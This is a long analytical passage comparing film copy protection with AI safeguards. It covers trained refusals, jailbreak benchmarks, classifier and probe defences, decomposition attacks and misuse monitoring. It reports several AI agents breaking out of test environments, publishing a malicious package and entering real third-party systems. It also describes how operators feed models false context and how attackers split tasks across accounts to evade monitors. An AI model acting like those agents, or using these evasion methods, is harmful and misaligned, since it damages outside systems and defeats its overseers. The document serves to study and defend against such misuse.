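A new version of AACS, which arrived in 2015 with the 4K disc format Ultra HD Blu-ray, used hardware to protect films on PCs. To play these discs, a PC needed SGX, an Intel feature that creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. According to *Full AACSess* (2023), the summary of a talk at the 37C3 conference, almost nothing about weaknesses in the new system became public in the following years, largely because of SGX. Researchers eventually got past the new system's protection, but it held up far better than CSS or the first AACS.

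Then Intel dropped SGX from its consumer chips, beginning with the 11th generation of its Core processors. Intel confirms that PCs with these chips can't play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Brinkmann brought the problem to wider notice in January 2022 in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*.

CyberLink makes PowerDVD, a popular disc player for PCs. Its licence required hardware protection during playback, and the company explained on its forum that SGX was the only suitable protection available. CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* says that supporting the discs on newer chips was "no longer feasible". The company advised customers who wanted to keep watching their discs to stay on 7th- to 10th-generation chips, and to check before updating Windows or Intel's drivers. People who had paid for the discs and the software had to keep old computers to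 play them, while pirated copies would also play on newer ones.

In *Rising to the Challenge*, Rao writes that Intel had moved its plans for PCs towards other security features but would continue SGX on its Xeon server chips. His examples of server customers include hospitals and insurers that analyse pooled data without showing it to each other. These organizations want to protect their own data, whereas the owner of a home PC gained only permission to play a disc. If an AI safeguard depended on a feature in customers' computers, a chip company with other priorities could withdraw that feature too.

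PowerDVD also shows why a defence that can be updated may stay out of date. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study of SGX in real products, found that computer manufacturers took almost two months to release fixes for major SGX flaws. The fixes were also a nuisance for ordinary users to install. PowerDVD kept accepting unpatched machines because rejecting them would have shut out paying customers.

### Four tests, applied to AI

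The protections that held up differ from those that failed in who holds the secret, whether one break can be reused by everyone, whether the company can renew the defence, and whether delaying a break is worthwhile. The table compares the older systems and the two main ways of supplying an AI model on these four points.

| System | Who holds the secret? | Does one break serve everyone? | Can the company renew the defence? | Is delay worth having? |
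|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | Every licensed player | Yes | Hardly, without replacing players and discs | Yes, while a film is new |
| AACS, first version | Every licensed player | Yes, for discs already sold | For new discs only | Yes, while a film is new |
| HDCP | A central authority, with a key derived from the secret in every device | Yes, once the master key leaked | Only with new devices | Yes, while copying needs special hardware |
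| Online game | The company | Rarely, for copying the game | Yes, on the server | Yes, between updates |
| Hosted model | The provider | Often, until the provider responds | Yes, on the server | Yes, for detection and repair |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody | Yes | For later releases only | Yes, if defenders use the time |

A hosted model is most like an online game, because the attacker never receives the weights. Biddle and colleagues explicitly excluded industrial secrets of this kind from their darknet argument, because companies don't distribute them to thousands of anonymous customers. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect such weights to leak. If a thief published them, though, the model would be like a disc that had already been sold, and the provider couldn't undo the release.

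A way of wording requests that gets past a hosted model's safeguards can spread, much as DeCSS did, and may work for many people because customers all send their requests to the same system. But the provider can change a classifier on its own servers, and the new version applies to every customer's next request, without anyone having to replace discs or install an update. The provider first has to learn that the method exists, which may take a while if the people using it keep it to themselves.

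Downloaded weights are in some ways less protected than a DVD, because the disc arrived encrypted and the weights arrive ready to use. Any refusals are stored in the same parameters as the model's useful abilities. Once a skilled person removes the refusals, they can publish the altered model, and others can run it without knowing how it was changed. The developer can strengthen the next release, as AACS's licensing body did with new discs, but the earlier files will keep working.

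Delaying piracy helps a film studio because people lose interest in old releases, while delaying attackers' access to capable AI models helps computer security because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. If a company finds and repairs a flaw before attackers have a model that can exploit it, it matters less when they later get one. Open-weight models follow the leading closed ones closely, so this period is short, and organizations that are slow to update their systems may benefit little. Delay also helps less against harms that have no equivalent of a software patch.

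### Where the analogy fails

DRM guards against copying, while AI safeguards are meant to prevent certain uses. A film player only has to check whether the customer has a valid licence, which the company can record in advance. A classifier on a provider's server has to judge what a request is for, even though a hired security tester and a thief may send identical requests. Keeping the weights on a server therefore protects well against copying but only partly against misuse. The GTG-1002 group, for example, misused Claude without having its weights.

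The losses also differ. A studio loses a little money on each illegal copy and can prosper despite thousands of them, but a single successful misuse of AI may do serious damage. A safeguard that failed as often as DVD copy protection could be disastrous, even though DVDs were very successful for the studios.

However, the provider of a hosted model has one advantage over a film studio. Once someone has made a single clean copy of a film, the copy protection no longer matters, and the studio can't take back a leaked film. Someone who uses an agent to break into a network may have to send requests for hours or days, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice and ban the account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. The provider loses this advantage when the harm lies in a single answer, such as a set of dangerous instructions, which the attacker can save and pass on like a film.

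The advice to compete on convenience applies to honest developers but not to determined attackers. Many people who copied films were potential customers, and a cheaper or easier service could win them back. An espionage agency won't give up its operation because the lawful product has improved. Many honest developers write their own scaffolds for ordinary reasons, and if a provider accepted only its own client, some of them would probably move to open-weight models, where no provider sees the requests.

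## Refusals trained into a hosted model

An attacker who writes the scaffold can leave out every safeguard that runs in it, but the model still behaves as the provider trained it. Models from the large providers usually decline some requests, such as a plain request to break into a named company's network. The attacker can't delete this behaviour from a hosted model, because the weights stay on the provider's servers. The attacker can still influence it by choosing what the model reads.

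### How training produces a refusal

A language model is first trained to continue text of almost any kind, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) lists the usual methods as supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjusts the model's weights until it tends to reply in the same way. Preference optimization uses two replies to the same request and makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies or works through whole tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores.

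The scores may come from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from a model applying written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Fokou objects that both methods make a model more likely to refuse but don't limit what an agent built on it can do.

Anthropic has a training exercise that teaches agents when to give up. Developers make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and the company chose it despite slightly worse results on its alignment tests. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained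 it further with more of these exercises. A grader scored how far each model argued its way past prohibitions, from 1 (best) to 10. The retrained copy averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen. A hosted model's caution therefore depends partly on how much inconvenience its provider thinks customers will accept.

Trained refusals carry over to any scaffold because the same weights produce every reply. Training changes the model *M*, and the operator supplies only the context *c*, so Claude Code and an attacker's own program both get their replies from the same *M*.

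Some of the good behaviour that users see, however, comes from the provider's system prompt rather than from training. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and dealt with this largely by updating the same system prompt. An operator who calls the model from a separate scaffold doesn't get those instructions, so a safety score measured in the provider's own app may overstate the safeguards an attacker faces.

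### The operator writes what the model judges

The provider's training determines how likely a model is to refuse in a given context, but the operator chooses the context. This matters most for requests that a hired security tester and a thief might both send, such as a request to attack a bank's login page. The GTG-1002 group and CyberCartel both posed as legitimate testers.

An agent can investigate a request only through its tools, and the attacker's scaffold runs most of those tools and reports their results. A person in the same position could phone the bank to check the story, but if the model asks for a signed contract, the scaffold can supply a forged one. Training a model to refuse all such work would block legitimate testers as well as thieves, so providers let models accept some plausible stories.

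Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows how strongly a false description of its environment can affect a model. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, with no attacker involved. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is standard, the tests ran without the classifiers that protect Anthropic's released models, so little besides training could have stopped the models.

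Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It tried to get the practice target to install a malicious package by publishing one on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably run by security companies that scan new software. One system leaked its login credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

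The model had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The copies had the same weights, so the difference was the context, which during the run had come to include a false premise and a long record of the model's own work.

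Anthropic also reran the model from chosen points in the record after editing what it had seen. When Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Adding one line that clearly identified the host as live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

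Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a message restating which systems were in scope came immediately before its turn, and in 40% when three of its own turns had passed since the message. A warning at the start of an attack that lasts for hours might have very little effect by the end, though Anthropic tested only these short gaps.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company's website but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched its fictional target. Anthropic reran the model from the moments around this attack with different clues added. Without them, it acted against the site in about 69% of runs. A domain record showing that the business was real and years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and the remaining activity was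 mostly harmless reading. A direct message from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

A clear instruction works, which is somewhat reassuring for an honest company. But an attacker won't send that instruction, and the attacker's scaffold can remove a site's warning before the model reads it. Unprompted doubts about who owned the site or whether the model had permission appeared in only 1.5% of Opus 4.7 reruns.

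When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it thought they were closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing their targets as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were too willing to risk harm to finish a task. Training can reduce the bias toward continuing, and Anthropic's newer models show less of it. Nobody forged evidence in these incidents, but even a perfectly unbiased model would struggle against an operator who did.

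The incidents are also weaker evidence about refusal because the models had been told to hack something and nobody had specified which systems were off limits. Some of the models also tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run and also broke into a third party's machine. A model's decision to stop takes effect only if the scaffold acts on it, and an attacker's scaffold can ignore it and prompt the model again.

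### Measurements of refusal

In 2024, researchers were finding that models refused less reliably as agents than as chatbots. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues built *AgentHarm*, a set of 110 malicious tasks, expanded to 440 with variations, in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. They gave each model simulated tools and measured how often it refused and how much of the task it completed. When asked plainly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of the tasks and GPT-4o about 49%. Adding a generic jailbreak, wording designed to get past a model's safety training, reduced refusals to about 17% and 14%. The jailbroken agents could still carry out multi-step tasks.

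In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), Kumar, Lau and colleagues tested agents that operate a web browser. Models that refused a harmful request in a chat window often attempted it when they had a browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, and one based on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63.

Those models are long out of date, and developers have since paid more attention to agents in training. In cybersecurity tests using Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused more legitimate ones. Progress hasn't been steady. Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more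 often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

A model that refuses most plain requests may still comply with an attacker who keeps trying. If it refuses each attempt independently with probability *r*, the chance that it refuses all *n* attempts is *r<sup>n</sup>*. A model that refuses 99% of the time would have about a 37% chance of refusing all of 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests will fail however often someone rewords them and an attacker learns from each refusal. The provider may also ban the account long before the hundredth attempt.

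After the summer's incidents, Anthropic tested its models under more pressure than a plain request applies. An automated auditor simulated an environment around each model and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In one scenario, the model could solve a capture-the-flag exercise only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. In another scenario, the model couldn't finish a coding task without crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

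| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture-the-flag | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, so good behaviour in one kind of task doesn't guarantee it in another. In all the harmful runs Anthropic reviewed, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded this less often than Mythos 5 did, and when they did conclude it, they acted on it less often.

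The models were right, since the environments were simulated. Anthropic also warns that the auditor's efforts probably push the rates above what a fixed test would produce. These tests measure whether a model respects limits that somebody has set, but an attacker's scaffold may set none, so they are better evidence of a model's general caution than of how often it would refuse an attacker.

### What providers stop the operator from writing

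Providers can't verify what an operator tells the model, but they can stop the operator from writing part of the model's output. Another experiment shows how much this could matter. Anthropic reran an internal research model from the point where it had recognized a real company's name, and in some runs wrote the opening of the model's reasoning. The model backed off in every run where that opening stated that the environment was real, and in none where it stated that the environment was simulated.

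Customers can't write Claude's reasoning in this way. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, the API returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, in a field called a signature, with at most a readable summary beside it. When the scaffold sends the reasoning back with the next request, the API uses the signature to verify that Claude produced it. Customers can still leave out reasoning from some earlier turns.

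Newer Claude models also tie the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API checks whether the system prompt, the list of tools or any earlier message has changed since the model produced the reasoning. If so, the API either returns an error or drops the affected reasoning and continues, depending on the developer's setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that since 9 November 2026 the check has covered every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. With Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August.

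Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains that the check was introduced to protect against distillation, in which someone uses a model's output to train another model without permission. People had been editing earlier messages to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning. The check also makes it harder to rewrite a conversation halfway through while keeping the model's reasoning, which helps against other misuse. But it only detects changes, so an operator who tells the same false story from the first message onwards will pass it. The API also accepts turns written by other companies' models, because many honest developers use several models in one conversation.

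Google has a looser version for its Gemini 3 models, described in *Thought signatures*. It requires signatures with the model's tool calls made since the user's last message, but doesn't validate earlier turns. Google also allows developers to insert tool calls that Gemini didn't make, though it strongly discourages this. It presents signatures as a way to preserve the model's train of thought between steps, so it isn't surprising that they are weak as a security measure.

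Anthropic has closed a more direct route on its newer models by ending prefills, in which the developer writes the first words of the model's answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended the technique to developers, for example to skip a preamble or keep Claude in character during role-play. The API now rejects prefills for Claude 4.6 and later models, and for Mythos Preview. The latest models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, also reject requests that force the model to call a tool. Where the API still allows forced calls, the reply begins with the tool call, so the model can't reason about the request first. These limits don't cover the older models still on sale, some of which accept prefills, and they don't stop the operator from inventing complete earlier replies from the model.

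Tools on the provider's servers give the model some results that the operator didn't write. Anthropic's *Tool reference* separates server tools, such as web search and code execution, from client tools, which the customer's application runs. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the API runs the search or code itself and puts the result straight into the same reply. The operator therefore can't alter a search result before the model first sees it. But an attacker can leave these tools off, or write the web page that the search finds. OpenAI offers a similar set of tools, according to *OpenAI Server Tools*, part of the documentation for Symfony, a software framework that connects to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's set also includes tools on remote servers that other people run, and OpenAI can't vouch for what those servers return.

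Since November 2026, Anthropic has also let developers opt in to storing conversations on its servers, so that each request contains only the new messages. Anthropic then has its own copy of the earlier turns, though it introduced the option to make requests smaller and replies faster. Making it compulsory would stop operators from replacing the history between requests, but it would also disrupt ordinary scaffolds that trim long conversations or switch between providers. Operators would still write every new message and report the results of every client tool.

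### What refusal costs an attacker

Refusals created extra work for the attackers in the public record, who prepared cover stories, split up tasks or kept fallback code ready. These measures probably took a capable group little effort once it had built them into its scaffold, since the software could reuse them against every target. Refusals are a bigger obstacle for someone who types a harmful request, is refused and doesn't know what else to try. Nobody has a good count of the people who give up then, because they leave no victims and may never do enough to get banned.

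A refusal also has no effect outside the conversation in which it occurs. The scaffold can discard it, start a new session and send a different version of the request, and the model will have no record of the earlier refusal. The model may also never receive a request it would refuse, because, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, harm can come from a series of steps that are each harmless. They add that training aimed at single exchanges still works poorly on long tasks. Each of GTG-1002's agents received only its own small task, while Anthropic's servers received the requests from all of them.

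## What the provider's servers can detect and block

The provider can check every request that an attacker's scaffold sends to a hosted model, and every reply. It can also store many requests and compare them, which a model answering a single request cannot do.

### One request, from prompt to review

Suppose an attacker's agent has scanned a company's network for weaknesses. The scaffold sends the results to the model with a request for code that exploits one of the weaknesses. An input classifier can score this prompt before the model writes anything, and the provider blocks the request if the score is above its threshold.

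If the prompt passes, the model processes it through many layers of calculation. The intermediate numbers, called activations, reflect what the text is about, and a probe combines them into a score with very little extra computation. An output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and can cut it off partway. Ending the reply before a command is complete can stop an agent, because the scaffold then has nothing to run. But the provider can't take back text it has already sent, so a late cutoff may leave the attacker with a useful fragment.

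The provider can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of returning an error. Fable 5 launched with a system that does this, passing certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The provider may also answer a suspicious request and log it, so that automated systems can later search the stored traffic for patterns and staff can review the results and ban accounts.

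An attacker who controls the scaffold can't switch off these safeguards, because they run on the provider's hardware. Anthropic loosens some of its cybersecurity classifiers for approved security professionals, but it ties that permission to the customer's account, so an attacker can't get it by rewriting a prompt.

However, the checks cover only what reaches the server. The scaffold can describe a real company's machine as a practice target, and the classifier cannot independently verify that description. The prompt includes the operator's purpose only if the operator states it, and the operator may lie. The provider cannot detect or block work done on other models, such as CyberCartel's use of Grok and Kimi.

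### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of one family of classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get harmful answers to nearly every question in a subject. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use to a novice trying to make a weapon, who would need correct answers to a long series of questions and couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

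Training starts from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifier should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of the properties of household chemicals but not of how to purify restricted ones. A model without safety training writes sample requests and replies, some allowed and some forbidden. Software then translates and rewords the samples and adds known jailbreaks, and a model generates new attacks. Anthropic used the results to fine-tune two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one for prompts and one for replies. The reply classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real cases of misuse.

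Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a method, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions it answered. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody submitted a method that answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. The best participant got answers to six questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's, counting all their attempts together.

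The exercise also exposed a fault in the surrounding software, which for a time sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Even an accurate classifier gives poor protection if the server is slow to cut off a flagged reply.

To illustrate the value of partial success, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a weapons process, in line with their best participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step process is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. Missing answers would hinder an expert much less if they could fill the gaps without help.

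Few customers would have accepted the prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for a model that relied on trained refusals. But Anthropic hadn't put this version through the human contest, so the thousands of hours of failed attacks are evidence only of the prototype's robustness.

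Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards, and found that classifiers added far more protection than trained refusals did. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with trained refusals. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Even the model with no safety training had a low rate, probably because many participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

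### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later red-teaming got past this design, in four cases with universal jailbreaks, because its classifiers could miss harmful content when they scored a prompt or a reply in isolation. Two of the attacks also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. That matters to an attacker who chose the hosted model for its ability, although Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce it less.

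Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with its prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version this check is a linear probe. At token *t* it calculates

*p<sub>t</sub>* = σ(*w* · *a<sub>t</sub>* + *b*)

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the list of the model's activations, training sets the values of *w* and *b*, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd word doesn't set off an alarm. The probe is cheap because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

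When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Together they make fewer mistakes than either alone because they tend to err on different cases. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests to be refused.

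Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a vulnerability as serious if an attack got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier pair | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
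| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well supported. The gain in security is less certain, because the final vulnerability rate rests on one vulnerability in about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many queries at the rate for the design with two separate classifiers, so the difference could easily be chance. Experts outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The drop in refusals is also smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but they measured the earlier design at 0.073%.

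All of these tests concerned questions about weapons, and Sharma and colleagues left open how well classifiers would work outside a chatbot.

### Real-time blocking of cyberattacks

In June 2026, alongside their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues announced that Anthropic had begun blocking individual requests that involve prohibited cyber activity on its most capable models. They also said the company was developing ways to detect patterns typical of agents, such as long attacks that run without human intervention.

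Anthropic has since described how Fable 5's classifiers sort cyber activity. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders do it.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, theft of data, sabotage of physical systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
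| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models also block prohibited and high-risk activity in real time, though customers can get approval for some high-risk work.

Using a classifier to block penetration testing for everyone weakens the cover story that GTG-1002 and CyberCartel both used, because the block doesn't depend on identifying legitimate testers. Real testers then have to prove who they are to the provider before they can do the same work.

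Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". If a jailbreak moves the boundary slightly, most of the requests that get through are ones the company didn't consider dangerous. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, so it blocked more legitimate work. The company can adjust the margin after launch, and it has since retuned Fable 5's biology classifier to flag many fewer harmless requests.

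Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and within days the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's own tests showed that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, so the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

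The repair took less than three weeks, but the 99% figure covers only that technique. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 for deciding which bypasses need the fastest response. A bypass scores higher the more it adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, the more tasks it works on, the less skill it takes to use and the easier it is to find.

Anthropic detected no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, but Fable was available for only about two of those nine months, and a few cases could have gone undetected. With an even chance of detecting each case, Anthropic would have missed all of three cases about one time in eight. Its monitoring did catch one group misusing a model of this class for distillation.

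### Decomposition

Decomposing a harmful task into smaller requests can defeat any check that judges one prompt or reply at a time. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) by pairing a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that often didn't.

One task was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus, the more capable model, received only the harmless part, a request for a sound solution. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, then edited the solution to add the flaw. The combination succeeded 43% of the time. Neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, because Claude nearly always refused the harmful version and Llama usually couldn't write the program.

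The size of the gain depended on the weaker model. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, succeeded about 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 graded the results, which is less reliable than grading by security experts. All of these models are now long out of date, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age. Claude's provider would have received an ordinary programming question and returned a good answer, so even a perfect classifier would have had nothing to block. The harmful step took place on a model the attacker could run privately.

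When an attacker sends all the pieces to one provider, a monitor that reads them together has a better chance of detecting the attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some contained decomposition attacks, and others contained prompt injections, in which a tool result carries hidden instructions to the agent.

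Pramod and colleagues examined when a monitor raises the alarm, as well as whether it does. In one transcript, an agent drafts a phishing email, commits at message 25 to sending it, collects the stolen passwords, and mails them to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have no basis, and one at message 71 would come too late. The researchers marked a "harm window" in each attack, from the agent's first harmful commitment until it carried out the overall goal, and credited the monitor only if its first alarm fell inside that window.

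The AUC measures a monitor's overall accuracy as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Monitors that read the conversation so far and scored the agent's latest action had AUCs of about 0.95 for decomposition and 0.99 for prompt injection. However, monitors that scored actions raised their first alarm inside the window in only 33–50% of decomposition attacks.

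Most of the mistimed alarms came early, during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm can still stop a real attack, so the low figures may be less of a problem for a provider than they appear. But honest users take similar steps, and a monitor that reacts to them will interrupt honest work. With most of the models tested, the monitors also flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. A provider looking for attackers might want to know about those attempts, but flagging them would give it more alarms to review.

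These results probably overstate how well the monitors would do against a determined attacker. A single model wrote all the completions and simulated the tool results, and Pramod and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't measure robustness to someone trying to evade the monitor. Each monitor also received one continuous conversation, whereas GTG-1002 divided its work among many agents.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

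Pramod and colleagues let their monitors flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A provider with millions of customers would need a far lower rate, because attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Take a purely illustrative case with one million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It finds 90 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so it flags about 1,090 sessions and only 8% of them are real attacks. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

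*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same detector would raise almost 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually makes the detector miss more attacks.

A provider could reasonably refuse one request on such evidence, since an honest customer can rephrase it or complain. But if every session came from a different account, banning every flagged account would punish about 11 innocent customers for each attacker. The provider therefore needs people to review the alarms before it takes stronger action. A team could review 1,090 cases but not 100,000.

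The provider can use account history to filter out many false alarms before a person reviews them. Suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and ten of those accounts belong to attackers. If the provider reviews only accounts with at least two flagged sessions, it will almost certainly catch all ten attackers. If false alarms are independent, only four or five honest accounts will also meet that threshold, so about two-thirds of the accounts reviewed will belong to attackers.

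In practice, false alarms aren't independent. A legitimate security tester may set off the same classifier every day, and a longer history will make that customer look more suspicious. The calculation also assumes that the attacker keeps using the same account. If the 100 malicious sessions came from 100 accounts, the rule of two alarms would catch none of them.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on detection. The proof assumes a provider with complete records of every request and unlimited computing power, but no way to tell when separate accounts share their answers. Three customers might each ask a harmless question for their own reasons, or one attacker might ask the same three questions through three accounts and combine the answers. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only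 those records will treat the attacker and the honest customers alike.

Sun and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theory: none of the ten defences they tested stopped the attacks within strict limits on how many honest requests a defence could refuse. Monitoring can still work against attackers who reuse accounts or leave other links between them. To stop the rest, they conclude, a provider needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable evidence of identity or a way to make new accounts costly.

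### Privacy and customers whose data is not retained

A provider has to store conversations to compare them over days or weeks. Many businesses don't want a supplier to hold their legal papers, medical information or source code, and some have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators who become suspicious later have no stored conversations to examine.

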